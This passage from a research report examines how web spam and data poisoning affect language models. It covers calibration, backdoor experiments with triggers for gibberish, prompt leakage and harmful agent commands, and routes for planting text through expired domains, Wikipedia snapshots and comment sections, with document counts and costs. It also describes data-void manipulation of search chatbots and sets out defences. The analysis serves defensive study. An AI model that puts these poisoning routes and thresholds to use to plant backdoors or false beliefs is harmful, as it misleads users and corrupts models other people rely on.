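When errors followed no rule and were as common as correct solutions, the larger models favored the correct solutions, giving them about 55% to 57% of the probability. A spam campaign that repeats one claim about one product is more like the false rule. Claims from rival sellers who each call their own product the best may partly cancel out, as the scattered errors did.

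Krestnikov also found an exception in which the models somewhat favored correct solutions over a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in each problem. The reason is unclear. Problems with a single correct answer are also very different from product reviews. But the models also showed no preference for the truth in Wikipedia paragraphs when a consistent substitution, such as "Japan" for every "France", had altered half of the text.

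*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) examined real training corpora and found that models answer a question more accurately when more documents mention the main names from both the question and its answer. The paper reports causal evidence for this as well as a correlation. Its document count does not distinguish documents that support the answer from those that contradict it, so the study does not show what happens when sources conflict.

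Theory suggests that obscure subjects are the most exposed to spam. If only five legitimate pages describe a small company's product, 40 spam pages about it would make up 89% of the total.

### Hallucination without false training data

A model can also make false statements when every document in its corpus is true. Kalai and Vempala considered arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch, which a model cannot work out from other facts. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a pretrained model's rate of hallucination about such facts is at least

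share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

The share of facts that appear only once estimates how many facts are missing from the corpus. A calibrated model has to leave some probability for those missing facts, but it can't distinguish them from plausible falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to questions and answers. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

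Both proofs assume error-free training data, so they cannot show how much harm spam does. Kalai and colleagues briefly discuss false training data under "garbage in, garbage out". They expect it to raise error rates and note that models repeat errors from their corpora, but they do not analyze the effect formally.

Spam could affect the bound even if its contents were true. A generated catalogue adds many prices and product codes that appear only once. This should mainly cause invented prices and codes rather than invented birthdays, because the bound depends on how often facts of each type appear.

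Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory in controlled simulations. Hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the corpus, by repeating them halved hallucination in some cases but made calibration worse. This trade-off is worthwhile if the repeated text is true, but spammers can repeat false claims just as easily.

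### Learning which sources to believe

The more hopeful part of the argument is that models can learn to discount unreliable text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on statements of who each alias referred to. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, the first used for statements that agreed with other training examples about the person and the second for statements that contradicted them.

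The researchers then trained the model on correct statements about new aliases. It learned more from the statements with the first tag, although nothing in this second round showed which tag was reliable. The effect was small, first became noticeable in a model with one billion parameters, and was stronger in larger ones.

When each reliability tag was right 95% of the time, the model learned more from false statements tagged reliable than from true ones tagged unreliable. Spam on a hacked site might likewise benefit from the site's good reputation, if the model can tell where the text came from. Domain-name labels would supply that information, and *The SMeL Test* (2025) suggests that they could help models learn to judge sources.

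Without such labels, a model has to rely on style. In *Formality is Favored* (2024), Li, Cao and colleagues trained Llama 2 on conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people. When a newspaper-style text and a social media post disagreed, the model gave the newspaper's version a higher probability 61% of the time. When a correctly spelled text and a misspelled one disagreed, it gave the correctly spelled version a higher probability about 60% of the time. In a separate set of models, the preference for newspaper style grew with model size.

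This preference should reduce the influence of crude comment spam but increase that of a paid article written like a news story. It also depends on which sources agree with the rest of the training data. When the researchers added enough biographies that agreed with the novel-style texts, the model came to prefer novel-style texts over newspaper texts. If spammers write most of the pages on a subject, a model could therefore learn to favour their style.

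False claims may be harder for models to recognise by their content. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which a model sees obviously true and false claims, then answers questions about surprising ones, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than a year there. Performance rose and fell during pretraining, so more training did not reliably make models better at distinguishing true claims from those that only sound true.

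### Brand recommendations and the problem of popularity

If spam influences models, their product recommendations are a likely place to see it. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) questioned 102 models about 42 types of product or service. The models most often named Nike when asked for a brand of running shoe, but most often chose Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick a favourite. The most common brand changed in this way in 26 of the 42 categories, usually from a market leader to a smaller brand.

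Part of this difference comes from pretraining. When Parikh prompted one base model with "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. After "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10. The model had therefore learned different frequencies for different kinds of sentence, so how often a brand appears in a corpus overall is a poor guide to what the model will recommend. Spam often takes the form of recommendations, so it could influence the model's advice more than its share of the corpus suggests.

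Other studies link recommendations to popularity. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) reports that six models most prominently recommended the brands with the most Google search interest, followed by those with the most online conversation. Advertising spending added little once the analysis accounted for the other measures. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found that models overwhelmingly chose well-known brands when the products were otherwise identical, but that this advantage disappeared when the products differed in quality. They could not separate the effect of seeing a name often from that of everything else a model had learned about the brand.

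None of these studies measured spam, and its effect would be hard to isolate by comparing brands. Affiliate marketers prefer products that already sell well, so a popular brand attracts more honest reviews and more spam. Suppose brand A has 1,000 honest pages and 500 spam pages, while brand B has 100 and 50. Brand A accounts for 91% of the pages whether or not a filter removes the spam. A model's strong preference for A would look like the result of spam even though the spam had no effect. A useful study would have to compare brands with similar sales and reputations but very different amounts of spam.

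Post-training can also change which brand a model chooses. Parikh followed three open models through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO made the models 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose the brand that the 102 models favoured, rather than the one they usually named first. Yet the training data contained almost no brand recommendations. Among one model's 260,000 pairs, Parikh found only three in which the better answer recommended the favoured brand.

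The same step also changed answers unrelated to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, one model gave pesto a probability of 5% before post-training and 67% after DPO. Parikh suspects that such preferences came from the models used to judge the answers. An odd recommendation from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of spam in its pretraining corpus.

### How post-training changes confidence

Post-training also changes calibration, often much more than spam plausibly could. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used the MMLU exam to compare the calibration of six open models before and after post-training. The table shows four of the models.

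| Model | ECE of base model | ECE of chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 |

The average ECE across the six models rose from 0.06 to 0.22, even though accuracy improved. The two versions of each model share their pretraining, so spam in the pretraining corpus can't explain the change. Part of the problem comes from the chat format. The chat models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the measure of confidence.

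The effect of post-training on calibration depends on the method. In one family of models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, calibration remained fairly good after training on example answers but became much worse after DPO, which does not reward accurate probabilities as log loss does. Training on example answers can also worsen calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that it improved calibration in 104 of 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure.

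Developers' tests also encourage guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a wrong answer also scores zero, a model with a 10% chance of being right should guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

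Two companies could therefore train on the same corpus and release models that guess at very different rates. Researchers can't infer anything about spam from those rates alone, and the developers' reports provide little other evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked reports on recent models from nine major families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

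### An experiment that could settle the question

No published experiment appears to vary the amount of commercial spam in a corpus and measure the effect on calibration. Researchers could combine real spam with invented facts to control both the style of the text and the truth of its claims.

Researchers could use Essential-Web's spam labels to build versions of a corpus that are equally long but contain different amounts of real spam, such as 0%, 2% and 10% of the tokens. They could also invent several thousand products and write honest pages that state, for example, each product's battery life. Adapted spam pages would give a different figure. The spam would be obvious for some products and imitate an independent review for others.

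The researchers would then ask each base model about the invented products, in neutral wording and in the style of an advertisement. With 100 honest pages and 40 spam pages per product, a model influenced only by frequency would give the false figure a probability of about 29%, however the spam is written. If models learn to recognise spam, obvious spam should have little effect on answers to neutral questions, but disguised spam should still push the probability toward 29%.

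The researchers could also measure calibration on real subjects, from loans to astronomy. The models should have at least a billion parameters, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw little sign of learned trust in smaller language models that started from ordinary pretraining. Repeating the training runs would show how much the results vary by chance, and giving every model the same post-training would show how much of any difference reaches users.

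## Poisoning experiments and the comment spam route

Data poisoning can use the same channels as web spam, but it targets a model instead of a search ranking. The danger depends on how much planted text it takes to change a model, and on whether an outsider can get that much through a crawl and its filters. Experiments show that a few hundred documents can be enough for the simplest kind of attack. There is much less evidence on whether an outsider can get them into the training data, and the best of it is a 2026 estimate for comments on other people's web pages.

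### Attacks that survive post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether text planted in pretraining still affects a finished chatbot. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied Chinese tokens.) They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from planted conversations between a user and an assistant. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first on example answers and then with DPO.

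Three of the four attacks were backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular string, called a trigger. The fourth, which had no trigger, trained the models to prefer one product to another, such as HP printers to Epson ones, or to get a factual comparison wrong.

| Attack | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
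| Repeat the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favour one side of a comparison | No | Models preferred the planted answer more often than clean models did |

The largest model, for example, answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

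Commercial spam most resembles the attack on comparisons, which affects everyone who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues used a lot of text for that attack, about a million tokens for each of the 100 comparisons they planted if these shared the budget equally. They did not try smaller amounts for it, but they did for the gibberish attack, which still clearly worked at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens in total. Without the trigger, the models poisoned with that attack produced text that looked no different from that of clean models, so a routine test would miss the backdoor.

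### Medical misinformation

A 2025 study by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* tested the effect of false medical claims in training data at the same low rate. According to NYU Langone, a hospital system whose researchers worked on the study, the team simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular training corpus. In the main result, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles that a language model had generated for $5.

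According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the increase is modest and applies to answers to adversarial prompts. It therefore doesn't show how often an ordinary patient would get worse advice. The more worrying finding is that the poisoned models scored as well as before on standard benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would not notice the attack.

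### Why 250 documents can be enough

If poisoning a model required a fixed share of its training data, attackers would have to place more text as corpora grew. A 0.1% share of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens is 15 billion tokens, far more than most attackers could place. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on this share in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, every model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each corpus in which a trigger was followed by gibberish.

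The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers also trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the rate of planted text between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model was trained on.

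This fits with log loss, which rewards a model for matching frequencies. If a trigger occurs nowhere else on the web, the planted documents supply every example of what follows it, however large the corpus is. But the amount of honest text about a real subject grows with the corpus. Suppose one honest document per ten million tokens states a certain fact, and an attacker plants 250 documents that contradict it.

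| Size of corpus | Planted share of documents with the trigger | Honest documents stating the fact | Planted share of documents on the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 100% | 1,200 | 17% |
| 260 billion tokens | 100% | 26,000 | 1% |

To keep a 17% share in the larger corpus, the attacker would need about 5,400 documents.

This argument does not explain how a large model learns the trigger from so few examples among so much other text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. The German backdoor slowly weakened when the researchers continued training on clean text alone. They did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training.

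### Why a false belief is harder to plant

Gibberish is probably also easier for a model to learn than a false belief. To produce gibberish, the model only has to recognise the trigger and then spread its probability over many tokens. A false belief has to hold for many wordings of a question, and it usually has to compete with accurate documents.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) tested this competition by fine-tuning four small models on pairs of conflicting claims. On average, the models gave each claim in a pair a probability of 34% to 43%, compared with 60% to 66% for an uncontradicted claim. Two equally common claims therefore split the probability almost evenly, as the frequency argument predicts.

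In *Believe It or Not* (2025), implanting a false fact by fine-tuning typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or one to five million tokens. Less plausible facts needed more. These experiments started from finished models, so the numbers do not apply directly to pretraining, but they are well above the 250 documents that were enough to produce gibberish.

More complicated behaviour can also take more text to plant, even with a trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted an association between a trigger and a harmful command in the pretraining data of small models, then trained the models as agents that run commands on a computer. When the planted text made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, the backdoor survived clean post-training and became stronger with model size. With the more effective of two triggers,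 the smallest model produced the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts, and the largest, with four billion parameters, did so on 93%.

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts with the other trigger. With 2,500 planted documents, ten times as many as in Souly and colleagues' experiment, the command appeared in response to only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. So 250 documents is not a general threshold for poisoning a model.

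Post-training sometimes removes a backdoor, as it did with Zhang and colleagues' attack on harmful requests. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean DPO switched off a backdoor that the researchers had planted among the fine-tuning examples. This may have worked in both cases because the later training dealt directly with harmful requests. Developers have less reason to train a model on brand comparisons, such as whether Citroën is better than Renault.

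### Expired domains and Wikipedia edits

These researchers all put the planted text directly into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could get it there.

Their first method relied on expired domains. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content later. If a domain on the list has expired, whoever buys it decides what those users receive from it. Carlini and colleagues examined ten such image datasets. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of images with captions.

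The researchers looked for signs that someone had already done this and found no attack. In one dataset, a single domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was a domain squatter who returned an advertisement for every image request. Ordinary commercial spam had therefore entered the dataset by the route an attacker would use.

Buying domains works less well against text corpora built from Common Crawl, which stores its own copies of pages. The buyer can't change copies already in the archive, but can post new text for the next crawl.

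Carlini and colleagues' second method used Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, so a false edit can remain in a snapshot even if editors reverse it on the live site an hour later. The snapshot schedule was predictable, and the researchers estimated from records of past edits that an attacker who timed changes well could have poisoned the snapshots of 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below these figures.

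How much of a corpus an attacker can poison through Wikipedia depends on Wikipedia's share of it. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the data for OLMo, an earlier open model, and Zhang and colleagues calculated from this that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the total. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect only about 0.004% of the documents. The two calculations may use different units, which would matter because a Wikipedia article can be much longer than an average web page. Even so, an attacker who wants to reach most of a modern corpus needs a way into ordinary websites.

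### From a comment section to a corpus

Graf and colleagues found that poisoned text could enter training data through the comment sections that spammers already use. They estimated the probability of inclusion by multiplying three measurements.

| Condition | How the researchers measured it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | They searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for signs of comment software | 3.4% |
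| The comment survives text extraction | They replaced real comments in saved pages with planted ones and extracted the text | 71.9% |
| The page survives filtering | They applied the filters used for Dolma 3 | 5.5% |

The product, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, is about 0.0013, or 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

Most of the loss after posting comes from filters that judge the whole page. Only 28.8% of the pages passed the rules on features such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the English filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier. Deduplication made no difference. Pages with planted comments survived 5.5% of the time, not significantly different from the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. Repeated attempts to improve the survival of planted comments didn't significantly help. These results are consistent with a comment's survival depending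 mainly on the page around it.

Graf and colleagues found that automatically placed advertisements stay out of the scraped text. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages, and 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the advertising code, about three-quarters of the slots held an advertisement in a separate frame, which keeps its content out of the page's text. Another 5.6% contained text, but none of it came from an advertiser.

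The analysis left out sponsored articles and affiliate links because site owners choose or approve them. These are a large part of commercial web spam, and sponsored articles usually survive text extraction. The result for automatic advertisements therefore doesn't rule out advertisers paying to get text into a corpus.

### How many comments an attack would take

To get 250 documents into a corpus at an inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250/0.0013). Comment spammers routinely work on this scale because software makes each extra post almost free.

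But the 190,000 pages are a random selection from the crawl, and 96.6% of them have no comments. An attacker who skipped those pages would need only about 6,300 successful posts, because 4% of those posts (71.9% × 5.5%) would survive.

Other simplifications make the attack look easier than it is. The 3.4% counts every page with comment software, whether or not a stranger can post there. According to the paper's appendix, about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%, and the number of random pages needed would rise to about 820,000. The 23% is also uncertain, because the appendix lists 372,883 pages with comments, far more than the main text's entire sample.

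The researchers posted comments only on their own test copies of WordPress, the most common comment software, with settings that allowed anonymous posts. Real blogs often hold comments for approval or run them through spam filters, and you can't tell from a saved copy of a page whether its blog does this. The estimate also starts from pages that Common Crawl has already captured, so it leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns after the attacker posts.

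The biggest problem is that 250 comments contain far less text than 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, which is 3% of the amount that installed the backdoor. Nobody has shown that so little text would be enough to install one.

The number of comments an attacker would need to plant a false belief depends on whether the count or the share of planted text matters. If the attacker needs 0.001% of a corpus the size of FineWeb, that is 150 million tokens, or three million surviving comments, which would take about 76 million successful posts. If 3.4% of the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 crawl have comments, there are about 73 million such pages, and the attacker would have to post on essentially all of them. If a fixed count is enough,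 the attack could be thousands of times smaller.

### What planted comments did to models

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text can make a model favour one company over its rival. They wrote short exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. They mixed some of these exchanges into Dolma 3's web text, trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on it, and then instruction-tuned the models on clean data. For held-out questions, they checked whether a model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the promoted company or to the same answer with the names swapped.

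The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models preferred the planted side than clean models of the same size did.

| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% planted | Base model, 0.1% planted | After instruction tuning, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lowest poisoning rate, the effect on base models grew with model size. Part of the reason may be that larger models trained on more text, so the same rate meant more planted tokens. The 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 planted tokens at a rate of 0.01% and shifted by 9.5 points. A 709-million-parameter model trained on a similar number, about 284,000, at a tenth of that rate (0.001%) and shifted by a similar amount, 11.1 points.

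That comparison suggests that the count matters for brand preferences as well as for triggers. Another pair of models fits this pattern less well. The shift was 16.0 points in a model with 150 million parameters and about 600,000 planted tokens, but only 11.2 points in one with 1.3 billion parameters and 520,000 planted tokens. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the models also differ in size.

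Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, and more of it in larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest kept about 14%. The test used 60 held-out questions, 20 for each pair of rivals, so 2.6 points corresponds to fewer than two questions. A real comment would usually lack labels marking it as a question and answer. When the planted text had no such labels, the largest base model still shifted by 18.2 points, but the shift disappeared after instruction tuning.

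These results are more reassuring than those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that slanted comparisons persisted through post-training in models of up to seven billion parameters. The two groups used different corpora, planted comparisons and post-training data, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Commercial models are far larger than the models in these studies and go through much more post-training. Extrapolating Graf and colleagues' trend to commercial models suggests that the effect would disappear, but Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for a backdoor in agents.

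Another obstacle is that some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in a cleaner style before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite pages that contained planted text.

| Planted text | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Claim that one brand or product is better | 65.3% |
| Trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% |
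| Trigger followed by a repeated question | 1.0% |

The rewriting model was supposed to improve the wording of each paragraph while keeping its meaning, so it could drop a nonsense string but was meant to keep a claim about cars. Rewriting therefore protects against nonsense-string attacks, which need the fewest documents, but does much less against the slanted claims a spammer would want to plant.

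### Defences against planted text

Ordinary quality filters catch planted text that looks strange. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes an indirect attack in which a model learns a secret response that never appears in its training text. A standard quality classifier rated all of the planted documents as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to make them look natural. Fluent text is harder to catch, and Zhang and colleagues expect most filters to miss their planted comparisons, which are written in ordinary English.

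Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the rest of the page. A developer could remove them during text extraction or run them through a stricter filter. This would keep bad comments from entering the corpus along with good articles, and would also remove ordinary comment spam. But removing all comments would discard useful discussion, including corrections to the article.

They also propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. If 3.4% of pages have comments and 23% of those are open, the rule would affect only about 0.8% of crawled pages. It would not address paid articles, hacked sites or domains that the attacker owns.

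Developers could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. An attacker who posts on thousands of old blogs in one week would stand out, because most old posts no longer attract comments. But the check needs at least two copies of the page, and on an active site nearly all legitimate comments are new too.

Site owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating comments. In Graf and colleagues' appendix, about 85% of the pages with comments run on WordPress, so a change to its default settings could protect many sites at once.

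Carlini and colleagues recommended that datasets distributed as lists of web addresses include a cryptographic hash of each file, which changes if the file does. Six of the ten datasets adopted this. However, harmless changes to a file also change its hash. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because sites had resized or re-encoded the images.

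For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back to give editors time to correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

Common Crawl has no trusted originals to compare pages against and no editors to correct them. Carlini and colleagues suggest that users could trust a piece of content only if it appears on many different websites. This would stop someone who controls a few pages, but link farms and content networks publish the same claim on many sites.

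Other defences work after training. Alber and colleagues built a program that checks a model's medical statements against a database of accepted relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content in their test, and about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. No comparable database exists for commercial recommendations, such as which air fryer is best or which lender is most reliable. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs, which works whatever the trigger is.

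Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant their own harmless backdoors in large training runs, at several rates, and test for them at the end. This would show how much planted text gets through a full commercial pipeline and how much of its effect survives post-training. Outsiders cannot measure either with models of a few billion parameters.

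## Spam aimed at chatbots: retrieved pages or trained memory

A spammer who poisons training data has to wait for a developer to crawl the page, filter it and train a new model. Spam can reach a chatbot's users faster through web search, which many chatbots use while they answer. The model writes search queries, a search system returns pages, and software places passages from some of them in the model's context, next to the user's question. The model then writes an answer from all of this text, without any change to its parameters.

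If a page the chatbot retrieves recommends a fake shop, the model can repeat the recommendation even if the shop's name appears nowhere in its training data. An answer influenced by spam is therefore usually not evidence about what was in the model's pretraining data.

### Telling retrieval from memory

Researchers can use a few simple tests to tell whether spam in a chatbot's answer came from retrieved pages or trained memory. One test uses the model's training cutoff, the date after which its developer collected no more training text.

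| Test | Sign of retrieval | Sign of memory | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn search off and ask again | The claim disappears | The claim remains | Without search, the model may decline to answer |
| Compare the page's date with the training cutoff | The page is newer | None, since an older page fits both explanations | An older page may contain the same claim |
| Ask again after the page goes offline | The claim disappears | The claim remains | Copies of the page may survive elsewhere |
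| Change the search results but keep the model | The answer changes with them | The answer stays the same | Outsiders rarely control a chatbot's search system |

The first test is the easiest. In one of the cases of gambling text, for example, search was already off, which ruled out retrieval.

Links are a weaker clue to where an answer came from, because a chatbot can use a page without linking to it or link to a page that merely agrees with something it learned in training.

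Retrieved pages and training can both contribute to the same answer, so each test needs many repetitions. Suppose a chatbot recommends one air fryer in 70 of 100 answers with search on and 30 of 100 with search off. When researchers remove the manufacturer's paid reviews from the search results, the figure with search on falls to 32. The retrieved reviews then account for about 38 of the 70 recommendations. The remaining 30 or so could come from training and might reflect old spam, honest reviews or the brand's popularity.

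### Invented facts

An invented fact makes the source easier to trace, because no model can have learned it before someone made it up. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users he was a renowned hot dog eating champion. He had made up the claim to show how easy this was.

For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 120 questions to ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's AI search and several Chinese services, and recorded which websites the answers cited. The 20 most-cited sites received between 20.5% and 70.8% of the citations, depending on the service. Many of these sites accept posts from anyone. The researchers also tested 22 publishing platforms and found that 15 put up little or moderate resistance to a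 new account and its first posts.

The researchers then invented a concept that did not appear on the web and posted articles about it on platforms that the services often cited. The articles contained markers, such as made-up names and figures, so that the researchers could recognise their text in an answer. Eight of the ten services cited the articles within seven days, the fastest after 24 hours and the slowest after more than five days. A developer could hardly have crawled the articles, trained a new model on them and released it in that time, so the services must have retrieved them.

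The invented concept was an easy case because no other pages competed with it. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, notes that posts on other topics mostly failed to appear in the English-language services' answers.

The choice of website also mattered more than the number of posts. In five comparisons on subjects with little competition, one article on a favoured platform appeared in answers sooner than articles on a less favoured one. The best result for a less favoured platform took 20 posts. The researchers' own WordPress blog was still uncited after a week and 40 posts. Spam aimed at retrieval therefore needs different tactics from spam aimed at training, because a search service can ignore an unknown blog that a pretraining pipeline may accept if its text passes the filters.

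### Subjects that nobody else has written about

Search specialists call a subject with little or no reliable coverage a data void. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a made-up supplement called Ulvexa. A promoter praises it in a parents' forum, and a parent then asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe for children. The model is unlikely to know the name from training, so it searches and may find only the promoter's pages.

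Guerra and colleagues created 56 data voids and published one page for each. They questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in excited, neutral and skeptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of answers, nearly always with a link. When the page was on an established website, or on a new one that the researchers had submitted to search engines, it appeared in 42.3%. If the researchers tested each level of visibility about equally often, pages on new sites they had not submitted appeared in less than 10% of answers.

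A skeptical question helped only slightly. The chatbots attached a warning to 26.8% of the planted content that they cited or used.

These rates apply to people who ask about the promoter's chosen term. Guerra and colleagues did not test broader questions, such as which supplements are safe for children, for which a chatbot would draw on far more pages.

A chatbot may rely on another page even when an official source exists. The SEO company Ahrefs invented a brand, gave it a website with an FAQ, and published a fake investigation on the blogging platform Medium that contradicted the website. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* reports that Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Mode all relied on the Medium article and repeated its false claims about the founder's name and the company's location. One other model never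 repeated the false story, but it never used the official website either.

Models differ in how often they repeat false information from search results. The marketing agency Fractl placed an invented company among five real ones in simulated search results. According to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026), six of nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. Only the newest model in the test, Claude Fable 5, consistently left the company out and explained that it could not verify the company. Since the company existed only in the simulated results, the recommendations can't have come from training.

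### Fake shops in shopping advice

*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) describes a test of how often chatbots send shoppers to dubious websites. Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, ran the test in two rounds in September 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy their products and whether they had regional websites, and collected 6,795 answers.

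Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. Podqi's risky sites were shops that impersonated a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains that a scammer could buy later. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% gave the link without comment and 9% advised against it. The chatbots therefore recommended a risky site in roughly 5% of all answers.

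Risky sites appeared most often when the questions were about international delivery and regional websites, in 16% of answers. They appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones, which fits the idea that spam is most successful where there are few honest pages. The overall rate fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, so a single figure for a chatbot can soon be out of date. Podqi sells protection against the problem it measured, and because it used prepared questions, its results don't show how many real shoppers visited such sites or lost money.

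The test did not show whether the chatbots' answers came from retrieved pages or trained memory. A live counterfeit shop probably came from a search. But Antipov reports that the chatbots sometimes made up regional shops for brands that had none, which a model can do without any spam. An abandoned domain could be an old address from the training data, dating from when the brand owned it.

The evidence of retrieval is better in the case of Russell & Bromley, a shoe retailer whose name scammers used for fraudulent websites. OpenAI responded by removing the sites from its search index, according to TechStory. This only works if the chatbot finds the sites by searching. If the model had memorised their addresses, OpenAI would need to filter the answers or change the model.

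The security company Netcraft asked four chatbots about the login pages of large banks and retailers. Its *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports a lower rate, with malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 answers. The two results don't conflict, because Netcraft's questions were about bigger companies and a malicious link is a narrower category than a risky shop.

### Research agents and user comments

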